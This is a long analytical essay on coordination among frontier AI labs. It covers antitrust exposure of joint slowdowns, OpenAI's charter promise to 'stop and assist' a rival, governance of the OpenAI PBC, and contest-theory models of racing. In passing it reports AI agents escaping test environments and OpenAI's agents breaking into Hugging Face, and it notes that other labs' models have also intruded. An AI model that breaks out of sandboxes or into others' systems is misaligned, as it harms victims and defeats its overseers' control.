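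Of the companies' likely defences, the best is probably that they never made an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Public praise for a rival's proposal is stronger evidence than similar behaviour, but it does not show what each company promised to do. Altman's words are also ambiguous. Just after welcoming consistent safety requirements, he said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That could mean joint work on testing, with no limit on how fast any company develops AI. SpaceXAI can also argue that Lehane did not name it among the companies working with OpenAI.

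The companies can also argue that their statements were protected joint lobbying. The plaintiffs have tried to avoid this defence by saying that they object to private coordination without regulation or an exemption, not to requests for either.

A further defence is that nobody has suffered a loss yet. Damages require actual harm, though a threat of harm can be enough for an injunction. If a company delays a model, it can say it had its own reasons. Fortune reported, for instance, that OpenAI paused training in September after its agents again escaped a test environment.

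No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December. If it survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages from the weeks of talks that Lehane described. Those messages would be much better evidence of what the companies agreed, if anything, than the public statements are.

### The dispute over an exemption

The waiver Amodei wanted would need support from an administration already hostile to AI regulation. In August David Sacks, who had served as President Trump's AI adviser, said a regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune (2026)). After Amodei's essay, Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

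On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

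Such an accord gives the companies little protection if they coordinate their pace. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval would not have made a price-fixing scheme lawful. The state lawmakers' letter also gives them little protection, because companies that rely on state approval must usually show that state policy clearly authorises the restraint and that the state actively supervises it.

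Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and favour structuring safety talks without one until Washington takes the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

"Ruse" seems too strong a word, since Amodei asked for a narrow waiver and Altman said OpenAI could start without one. But the suspicion is reasonable, because labs that slow down together save research costs even when the technology is harmless. A sincere company and a cynical one could therefore make the same proposal, which is a reason to judge an exemption by its terms, including who sets the pace and who can inspect the results.

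Writing before the lawsuit, Felstead warned that the prospect of class actions and state enforcement could deter even cooperation that a court would eventually allow. But he opposes a general antitrust exemption and wants a narrow mechanism that companies cannot use as cover for ordinary collusion. Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel also preferred guidance to an exemption, though one doubted that developers had the right incentives and wanted regulation in advance.

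Another respondent suggested that a standards organisation could handle safety within existing law. This would suit the common standards that Amodei and Altman both support, but an AI developer that helped to write an unlawful standard could still owe triple damages. In 2004 Congress extended the limit on damages for registered research ventures to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

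### The November proposals

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from talks between companies to legislation. He proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", though in June his company had wanted the world to have the option of a pause.

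A law of this kind would largely solve the antitrust problem, but it would not end other lawsuits, and Amodei does not want it to. He writes that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also took two steps by itself. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. If each generation otherwise took 12 weeks and depended entirely on the one before, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 17 percent. The effect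 will be smaller if researchers can do much of the work with older models during the wait.

Hours later OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as a request for the labs to agree on limits.

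Downes (2026) objects in *People must remain in control of the future* that limits are not limits if they keep moving. The objection goes too far if a company really has to stop until it passes a safety review, but is fair as long as nobody has fixed the thresholds or chosen the reviewer. The two companies also want to limit different things. Amodei's speed limit restricts how quickly models improve, while OpenAI's thresholds restrict how capable they may become before new safeguards are ready. A company could respect one and break the other, so the rivals would first have to agree on what to measure.

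### Staying in the race without compensation

In a buyout or an ex ante licence, at least one laboratory usually stops and its owner receives something in return. In a joint venture, the members share the results. Under the proposed slowdown, every company would keep its laboratory and technology, and nobody would pay anyone. The companies therefore could not cite a new product or combined research as a benefit to competition, and would have to rely on safety instead.

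Without payments, a deal also has to benefit each company separately. Suppose a leader expects 40 from racing and a laggard expects 25. A slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage might be worth 65 to the leader and 20 to the laggard. Together they gain 20, but the laggard loses 5 and will refuse. The leader could pay the laggard between 5 and 25 to accept, but paying a competitor to hold back its research would greatly strengthen the antitrust case against both companies.

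The companies could also still speed up again. The table applies the first section's race model to two labs and to four, the number of defendants in *Buist*. The prize is 1, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the agreed pace maximises the labs' total value.

| | Two labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per lab when racing | 0.696 | 0.862 |
| Agreed success rate per lab | 0.270 | 0.200 |
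| Value to each lab when racing | 0.304 | 0.138 |
| Value to each lab if all keep the agreement | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| Value to one lab that cheats and is never caught | 0.433 | 0.325 |
| Average time to detection that just deters cheating | 11 months | 4 months |

The last row assumes that all the labs go back to racing once they discover the cheating. With four labs, the cheater has three slow rivals to beat instead of one, so the others have to catch it much sooner. If the labs also fear an accident, they have more to lose from a renewed race and can tolerate slower detection.

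Competitors can see when a company releases a model, but not easily what it trains in private. A company could delay its releases and use the stronger models internally, which would speed up its research. Even the developer may not immediately notice what its own models do. Nolan reports that Hugging Face, one of the companies OpenAI's agents broke into, contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

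Embedded evaluators are therefore the most useful part of Amodei's plan for preventing cheating. They would see training as well as finished models, and could probably detect a large breach within four months. But they would check each company against its own commitments under the first step alone. To enforce a common pace, they would have to tell a company's rivals when it broke the limit, and a plaintiff could use those reports as evidence of an agreement.

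## OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

Under the slowdown proposals of 2026, every AI company would stay in the race. OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its charter, first published in April 2018 according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). OpenAI worries there about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It will agree the details case by case, and suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

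The promise fits OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else achieve it, so it does not need to win the race. But the charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI thinks safety advocacy alone would achieve too little. OpenAI therefore has to race as hard as anyone until a better-placed project appears.

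### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI names nobody to decide whether a rival qualifies, so it would make that judgment itself.

Most rivals are "value-aligned" by their stated goals. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) quotes mission statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that all promise to benefit humanity, but argues that all three companies favour financial interests when these conflict with that mission. By that standard, none of them would qualify. OpenAI does not explain whether it would judge a project by its stated goals, ownership or conduct. "Safety-conscious" is a fairly low bar, since a lab can take the dangers seriously without having solved them, and it doesn't have to be more careful than OpenAI.

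OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition leaves open whether physical work counts and whether a system has to do the work as cheaply as people do.

The two-year trigger is only an example, and it has two possible meanings. The rival might need a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, or of building it within two years and before anyone else. The first section's race model, with equally matched labs, shows how much the difference matters.

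| | Two labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per lab when racing | 0.696 | 0.862 |
| Chance that a given rival would succeed within two years if it kept going | 75% | 82% |
| Chance that it succeeds within two years and before everyone else | 47% | 25% |

On the looser reading, every lab in the race meets the condition at the same time, while on the stricter reading an equally matched rival never meets it. In a race between two labs, a rival would meet the stricter condition by being about 12 percent faster than OpenAI, a difference nobody could measure reliably. With four labs, it would have to be about three times as fast as each of the others.

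"Stop competing" had a simpler meaning in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab. Today it could mean closing ChatGPT, or only ending work on more capable models. OpenAI could also stop its own research and sell the rival's model through ChatGPT.

The other project would also have a say in the case-by-case agreements, because it would have to accept OpenAI's help. OpenAI does not say whether it would still stop if the two sides failed to agree on terms. A company that wanted to delay stopping could keep negotiating while it trained more models.

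### Who would decide inside OpenAI

Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has belonged to a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the PBC's directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September.

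Shareholders can also remove PBC directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee. The Foundation started with 26 percent of the shares. If it voted against a removal, the removal would need the votes of about 90 percent of the remaining shares. Investors would struggle to remove directors for helping a competitor, at least until new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake.

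The Foundation's finances are probably a bigger obstacle. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that its stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026. It will also receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If keeping the promise halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $100 billion that it could otherwise spend on its charitable work. Its directors could sincerely believe that spending the money would do more good than keeping the promise.

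### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise. Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious project. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a broader shift from AGI and long-term risk to the economic and political effects of AI today.

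However, the promise was still on OpenAI's charter page on August 16, 2026, with the same wording as in a copy archived on April 8, before the new principles appeared. There is no sign that OpenAI has removed it since. Desmarais was right that the new principles omit the promise, but wrong to treat this as a repeal.

The promise has nonetheless become less prominent, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's newer ideas. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles, the first of which is democratization. Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was for nobody to have the ring. In November, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, described commercial competition as one way to prevent a concentration of power. Helping one project reach AGI first would reduce that competition. In the new principles,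 OpenAI does envisage working with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but that is closer to a joint pause than to one company leaving the race.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would carry out the promise. In September 2026 the group was still asking, and also wanted OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed.

### What the memorandum requires

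Before the 2025 restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company put the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The restructuring replaced that company, and OpenAI's first plan for the change did not mention the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on keeping the charter. Not For Private Gain reports that a Delaware official called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

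The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by both sides in October, commits the PBC to publishing the charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use to carry out its mission. If OpenAI took the page down, California would have a clear complaint. An edit to the page would be harder to challenge. California could argue that OpenAI agreed to publish the charter as it stood in 2025. OpenAI could reply that the memorandum lists the changes that need the Foundation's approval or 21 days' notice to the attorney general, and that rewording this charter is not on either list. (The notice rules do mention a "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the certificate of incorporation, a different document.)

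Publishing the promise also does not oblige OpenAI to keep it. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, says in its introduction that the commitment "remains binding". Yet Whitmer also signed Not For Private Gain's statement, which says that the commitment would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and that it is not there. The statement is more convincing. Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, but its only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help could not use it to sue.

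The memorandum makes the promise easier to keep. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If keeping the promise counts as a safety decision, investors could not easily claim that the directors had breached their duties by doing so. OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security". The Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, so it could enforce part of the promise to stop, but it has no stated power to make OpenAI help a competitor.

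The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission. Directors who refused to stop competing could argue that the mission required OpenAI to continue, and a court would probably hesitate to overrule them on such a question.

California is willing to sue OpenAI over safety. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, accuses the company of misleading the public and relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law. If OpenAI privately decided to ignore its promise but left it on its website, the state might try a similar argument, though nobody has tested it.

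### Has a rival already met the trigger?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival in early September 2026. If AGI is that close for OpenAI, a competitor with models of similar ability probably has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. Anthropic has also long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. On this argument, the promise's condition is already met, and OpenAI should stop competing with Anthropic and start helping it.

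OpenAI could argue that its own models already amount to AGI, so no rival can come close to building it "before we do" and the promise no longer applies. That would satisfy the wording but defeat much of the purpose, because the dangerous late-stage race would continue towards more capable systems, which the charter does not mention. If AGI has not arrived, OpenAI can dispute how near it is, but it would be hard to tell Anthropic that AGI is more than two years away while telling customers that it is already here.

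The companies also disagree about who leads. OpenAI announced in September that its GPT-6 Astra model had overtaken Anthropic and matched human performance on the AI benchmark ARC-AGI-3, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*. On the stricter reading of the trigger, a rival that is behind does not qualify. But OpenAI has an interest in claiming the lead, and the next release can erase it. On the looser reading, the ranking hardly matters, because a close second can still have a good chance of success within two years.

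Whether Anthropic is safety-conscious enough is also debatable. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that neither company was acting responsibly. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

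These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic is safe, but weaker reasons to deny that it is safety-conscious. Hubinger also said he believed the company was trying its best, and a lab that admits such a gap is aware of the danger. If OpenAI required a project to have a finished plan for superintelligence, probably none would ever qualify.

The case that Anthropic has met the promise's condition is fairly strong on the looser reading but weak on the stricter one, which requires a clear leader. OpenAI chooses which reading to apply, and nobody outside the company can make it choose the one that would require it to stop competing.

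### A promise with no price

In the race model, a lab needs at least 30.4% of the prize in return for leaving a two-lab race. OpenAI promised to stop and assist without asking for anything in return, which made sense for a nonprofit in 2018 but is harder to reconcile with having outside shareholders. Rivals probably can't enforce the promise under ordinary contract law, because they gave nothing in exchange for it.

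The promise also has no independent judge of whether a rival project qualifies. The MPEG-2 patent pool used an outside expert to check that each patent was essential, and OpenAI could similarly appoint an outside panel to assess rival projects. The panel would take that decision away from OpenAI, which has the most to lose, though it would not settle what AGI means.

A negotiated contract would not necessarily solve the problem. For years, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI also included a clause tied to AGI, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Although that clause was part of an agreement with another company and had an obvious financial effect, Willison reports that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026, the day after the new principles came out.

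"Assisting" could take several forms, with different legal risks.

| Form of help | Closest earlier arrangement | Main legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing models or research results | Ex ante licence | Usually the rule of reason, but riskier if OpenAI also agrees to end its own research |
| Sharing staff or computing power | Research joint venture | Milder treatment for the joint work, but not for a promise to close OpenAI's own programme |
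| Merging with the rival or selling to it | Buying the rival | Merger review, plus the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California if control changes |

The antitrust risk would begin when OpenAI started to carry out its unilateral pledge, because the case-by-case agreements would be between competitors. OpenAI could reduce the risk by stopping on its own and publishing its safety research for everyone, but the rival would then get much less help.

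The Foundation itself might try to help a rival. Under the memorandum, the PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, models and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The Foundation could perhaps use this right to lend researchers to another project. But the arrangements must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, which would make it hard to share OpenAI's most useful secrets with a competitor.

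No other leading AI developer appears to have made a similar promise. The closest is Anthropic's June 2026 statement about pausing together with other developers, but Anthropic did not offer to stop while a rival continued, or to help that rival finish.

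## How a promise to quit changes a rival's effort

If a developer promises to stop when a rival gets close, a rival that believes the promise expects an easy finish and so has more reason to get close. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist is meant to keep developers from rushing the final stage of the race, but it could also encourage them to rush the earlier stages.

No published study appears to have directly tested the effect of a promise to quit, either in an experiment or with company data. The best available guides are contest theory and recent models of AI races, although nobody in those AI race models can make this exact promise.

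### The contest

In the first section's race model, effort decides how soon somebody succeeds. A Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, leaves out time and looks only at who wins. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. With a prize of 100, a side that spends x against an opponent that spends y expects

100x / (x + y) − x

A side that spends x against a rival's y gains from spending a little more as long as 100y/(x + y)² is greater than 1. Two equal sides therefore spend 25 each. Each has an even chance of winning and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25.

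Suppose one side is close to finishing, so its effort counts three times as much and its chance of winning is 3x/(3x + y). Each side spends 18.75. The stronger side wins 75 percent of the time and expects to net 56.25, while the weaker side expects to net 6.25. Both spend less than in the even contest because extra effort is less likely to change the result.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A rival first chooses its probability of getting close, e, and spends 50e² to achieve it. If it fails, it enters an even contest with the other developer, the pledger. If it gets close, its effort counts three times as much in the final contest, unless the pledger has promised to quit. In that case the pledger quits and the rival gets the whole 100.

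The rival can expect 25 even if it fails. If it expects S after getting close, its best choice is

e = (S − 25) / 100

Without a promise S is 56.25, and with one it is 100.

| | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of getting close | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Rival's early spending | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Expected final-stage spending by both | 46.1 | 12.5 |
| Total expected spending | 51.0 | 40.6 |
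| Rival's expected payoff | 29.9 | 53.1 |
| Pledger's expected payoff | 19.1 | 6.3 |

The promise calms the finish and intensifies the approach. Total spending falls by a fifth, but early spending rises almost sixfold.

The pledger loses about 12.9 by making the promise. Only 2.0 of this comes from giving up a contest it would probably have lost anyway, and the other 10.9 comes from the rival getting close more often. A company that considers only what it would lose on the day it quits will therefore badly underestimate the total loss.

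In the example, only the rival can make an early push. Suppose the pledger can make the same push, and quits only if the rival gets close and the pledger does not. The promise then raises the rival's chance of getting close from 0.28 to 0.60, while the pledger's chance stays at about 0.28. If both developers make the promise, each has a 0.50 chance. Their total spending falls only slightly, from about 53 to 50, but the share spent on getting close is half, up from 15 percent when neither makes a promise.

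### Changing the terms

| | Rival's payoff once close | Chance of getting close | Early spending | Expected final-stage spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 56.3 | 0.31 | 4.9 | 46.1 |
| Plain promise | 100 | 0.75 | 28.1 | 12.5 |
| Rival must also meet a safety standard costing 20 | 80 | 0.55 | 15.1 | 22.5 |
| Pledger keeps 25 percent of the prize | 75 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Pledger keeps its word half the time, as the rival expects | 78.1 | 0.53 | 14.1 | 33.4 |
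| Third developer, no promise | 51.0 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 58.0 |
| Third developer, one promise | 56.3 | 0.45 | 10.2 | 53.5 |

A safety standard slows the rival's approach if the rival pays for the safety work only after getting close. The rival in the table expects to spend 11 on safety, which the last two columns leave out. The plain promise gives it no reason to spend anything on safety. If the standard cost more than 43.75, the rival would ignore it and fight for the prize. If it cost slightly less than that, the rival would do the safety work and hurry barely more than it would without a promise.

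If the rival must pay the 20 at the start, whether or not it later gets close, it will still pay. But it will then push as hard as under the plain promise, because it has already spent the money. An early standard therefore produces more safety work but does not slow the rival's approach.

Both sides can gain if the pledger keeps part of the prize. With a 25 percent share, the pledger expects 25 and the rival 37.5, each more than without a promise. Any share between about 15 and 44 percent leaves both better off. But such a promise looks much like a sale agreed in advance and would carry similar antitrust risks.

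A promise to quit loses most of its effect on a rival's effort when a third developer is racing, because the rival still has to beat that developer. Much of the benefit goes to the third developer, whose expected payoff when the rival gets close rises from 2.0 to 6.3. Even if only two developers are racing today, others may join. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that overconfidence increases the number of entrants.

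The pledger's help matters more when there is a third developer. It adds nothing with only two, because the rival is certain to win once the pledger quits. If there are three developers and the help makes the rival's effort count six times as much instead of three times, the rival's chance of getting close rises to 0.62 and expected final-stage spending falls to about 40.

A promise to quit speeds up the rival's approach less when the rival doubts it. Each additional ten percentage points of confidence in the promise adds about 4.4 points to the rival's chance of getting close. The worst case is a promise that the rival believes and the pledger then breaks. The rival spends 28.1 on the approach and the two sides expect to spend another 40.6 on the finish, for a total of 68.8, far more than if nobody had promised anything. A promise that the rival ignores but the pledger keeps would make the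 finish less intense without speeding up the approach, but a developer can't count on its rival ignoring the promise.

### What a self-interested developer would promise

Economists have studied commitments to a level of effort more than promises to quit. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that in a two-player contest, the favourite gains by committing to more effort than it would otherwise choose, and the underdog gains by committing to less. The underdog benefits because the favourite responds by reducing its own effort.

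Once the rival is close, the pledger is the underdog. If it could then commit to a level of effort, it would do best to choose 8.3 instead of 18.75. The rival would cut its own spending to 13.9, and the pledger's expected payoff would rise from 6.25 to 8.3. Complete withdrawal is a much larger cut than a self-interested underdog would choose.

Promising even this limited restraint in advance would lower the pledger's overall payoff from 19.1 to 17.6. The rival would expect a payoff of 69.4 after getting close, so its chance of getting close would rise to 0.44. A profit-seeking company would do better to say nothing until it had fallen behind.

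Commitment is less useful between equals. Possajennikov (2009), in *Commitment in symmetric contests*, proved for a broad class of contests that it cannot raise a player's payoff when there are two equal players, but can when there are more. Dixit found, however, that with many players and no clear favourite, the profitable commitment is to more effort. A developer in a close race among several labs would therefore want to promise more effort, which is the opposite of what OpenAI promised.

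### When haste is dangerous

The worked example counts what developers spend but not the accidents they might cause. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied AI teams that can finish sooner by neglecting safety. They found that having more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger. An exit promise should reduce both the number of teams and the hostility, because the developer making it would drop out near the end and accept another's success.

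They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. This complicates an exit promise, because the pledger has to know how close its rival is, and the rival may want to prove its progress. Publishing that evidence could also make other developers hurry.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more readily, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. If companies behave similarly, a laggard that quits removes a competitor that was especially likely to take risks. But the participants were choosing how to develop a technology, not whether to leave the race, and a company with lawyers and investors may behave differently.

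Even equally matched rivals can be strongly tempted to cut corners on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that can accept a safety penalty to gain speed. Under its formula, if a racing country's safety level is 0.85 and technological uncertainty is 0.1, racing while an equal rival pauses raises the country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A promise that makes getting close more valuable would give a rival more reason to trade safety for speed.

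#### Does removing one lab slow the others?

In Gan's model, each lab puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable when three labs race, but only 11 percent when two do. With two labs, the dangerous period lasts about 28 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent instead of 75. These figures describe two labs racing from the start, so they probably overstate the benefit of a lab quitting late. Even a late exit could come before most of the danger, though, because Gan places three quarters of it in roughly the last three months of a full-speed race.

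If a lab only slows down instead of quitting, the effect on its rivals is less certain. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough compared with the value each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. Otherwise they speed up. For rivals to slow down, the prize must be more than three times that value with three labs and more than eight times with four.

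Gan also describes an alternative that doesn't require anyone to quit. If every lab published its capability research at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, publication would fall short of this, because labs would keep some research private and foreign rivals would read what they published.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a reason to doubt that a laggard's exit helps by itself. In their model, two firms can slow down or speed up at any time, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the firms restrain themselves, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, whereas under an exit promise the laggard would quit. The catch-up is safe because the laggard adds no danger until it overtakes the leader.

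A laggard's exit would therefore reduce the danger only if the leader then slowed down. *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, suggests the leader might. In that model, a firm has at least as much to gain from pushing further when its rival's technology is more advanced, so a leader whose rival stopped early should stop no later than one whose rival stayed close behind. But this depends on the leader fearing a disaster enough to want to stop at all.

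### The temptation to stay

When the rival gets close, the pledger in the worked example gains nothing by quitting and expects to gain 6.25 by openly staying in the race. The rival prepares for a contest if the pledger does this, but may relax if the pledger pretends to quit. If the rival spends only 5 on finishing, a pledger that secretly continues would spend about 24 and expect to gain 37.5, six times as much as from openly breaking the pledge.

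In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release, because the longer a firm can cheat unseen, the bigger the lead it can build. A rival that expects this will keep up some effort as a precaution, so the promise reduces its effort by less.

Trust also affects whether a rival stops in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. Better monitoring helps eventually, but it can first make things worse, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first. A public promise might raise trust, but only if the firm would lose something by breaking it.

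The pledger can also avoid quitting by denying that its rival is close, which the charter's loose wording would make easy for OpenAI.

Giving the pledger a share of the prize only if it quits reduces its incentive to deny that the rival is close. With a 10 percent share, the pledger in the example would quit once it was at least 80 percent sure that the rival was close. With 25 percent, it would never gain by denying that the rival was close. With a larger share, it would want to quit and collect the share even if the rival was not close.

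AI developers often make vague promises to stop, even when no rival is involved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' commitments to halt development if their own safety measures proved inadequate. Four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got the highest score, 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. If companies are reluctant to bind themselves over a danger in their own laboratories, they will probably be more reluctant to do so for a competitor's benefit.

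### Investors and staff

The worked example assumes that the pledger is a single decision-maker who would lose only the prize by quitting. A real AI company would also give up income from its existing products, and its investors might resist. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "surprises are bad" and wanted changes to OpenAI's governance, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft could not overrule the board, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money.

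A board could in principle enforce an exit promise by dismissing executives who refused to stop. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that OpenAI's nonprofit board still had the formal power to dismiss its leaders but was very unlikely to use it, because Altman had gained much more control over the board. This was a journalist's assessment, made before OpenAI completed its restructuring. Still, Altman's dismissal and reinstatement in 2023 give any board good reason to expect a damaging fight.

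Even if the pledger quits as promised, its researchers can undo the effect of the promise by moving to another developer. Suppose the pledger closes its laboratory and its researchers join a third developer, doubling the effect of that developer's effort. The rival would then expect only 36 after getting close, less than the 51 it would expect if the pledger had stayed in the race. To prevent this, the pledger would have to keep its researchers employed, for example on safety work or on helping the rival.

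### Judges, contracts and shares

An outside judge could decide whether the rival is close, in a role similar to that of the expert panel in OpenAI's former AGI clause with Microsoft. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) described, that independent panel would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

That panel could check an announcement of AGI, but the published terms gave it no power to act if OpenAI stayed silent. This made sense when the worry was that OpenAI might declare AGI too early and cut off some of Microsoft's rights. With an exit promise, the greater risk is that the firm that made it stays silent, so the rival, or the judge itself, would need the right to start an inquiry.

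The judge would also need a test it could apply. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts reports that an earlier agreement between the two companies had defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. A profit figure is easier to check than "close to building AGI", but a dangerous system might earn little at first. In April 2026 the companies stopped relying on such a test for their revenue sharing, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". If two companies with billions of dollars at stake preferred a date to a technological milestone, anyone drafting an exit promise will struggle to define such a milestone.

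A signed contract could add a penalty for breaking the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers that may either act independently or promise to act safely and face sanctions if they break their word. It finds that this arrangement works better than punishing all risk-taking. In the worked example, a penalty above 6.25 would deter an open breach. Deterring a secret breach would take a penalty of 37.5 if the judge always discovered it, and 75 if the judge discovered only half of such breaches.

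The contract should probably not be with the rival. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), an analysis of EU law, warns that companies could break competition law by agreeing to an exit promise, even if nobody ever has to quit. A pledger could instead deposit money with an independent trustee, which would give it to charity if the judge found a breach.

The same analysis recommends that the pledger move staff from product development to safety research rather than shut down its AI development completely. This would lower the legal risk and keep researchers from joining another lab. It would also leave the pledger able to return to the race, which a sceptical rival would fear.

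If the winner had to give away part of the prize, developers would rush less to get close. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model developers that promise to donate much of any extremely large profit. They find that developers often benefit from joining, especially when the race is dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. In the worked example, an exit promise raises the rival's chance of getting close from 0.31 to 0.75. If any winner had to donate half the prize, the promise would raise that chance from 0.16 to 0.38.

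Shares in the rival would let the pledger profit from the rival's success, which would help with promises that lose their force once one side is ahead. But a pledger that owns the shares outright keeps them even if it breaks its promise, so in the example it would need about 21 percent of the rival before quitting paid better than continuing. If it got the shares only if it quit, slightly more than 6 percent would be enough.

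Large holdings of this kind already exist. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and the same agreement left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own. Microsoft has not promised to stop pursuing it, and its stake came from years of investment in a partner. Two direct competitors that exchanged shares to support an exit promise would have to justify the exchange under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which can apply even when the buyer doesn't take control.
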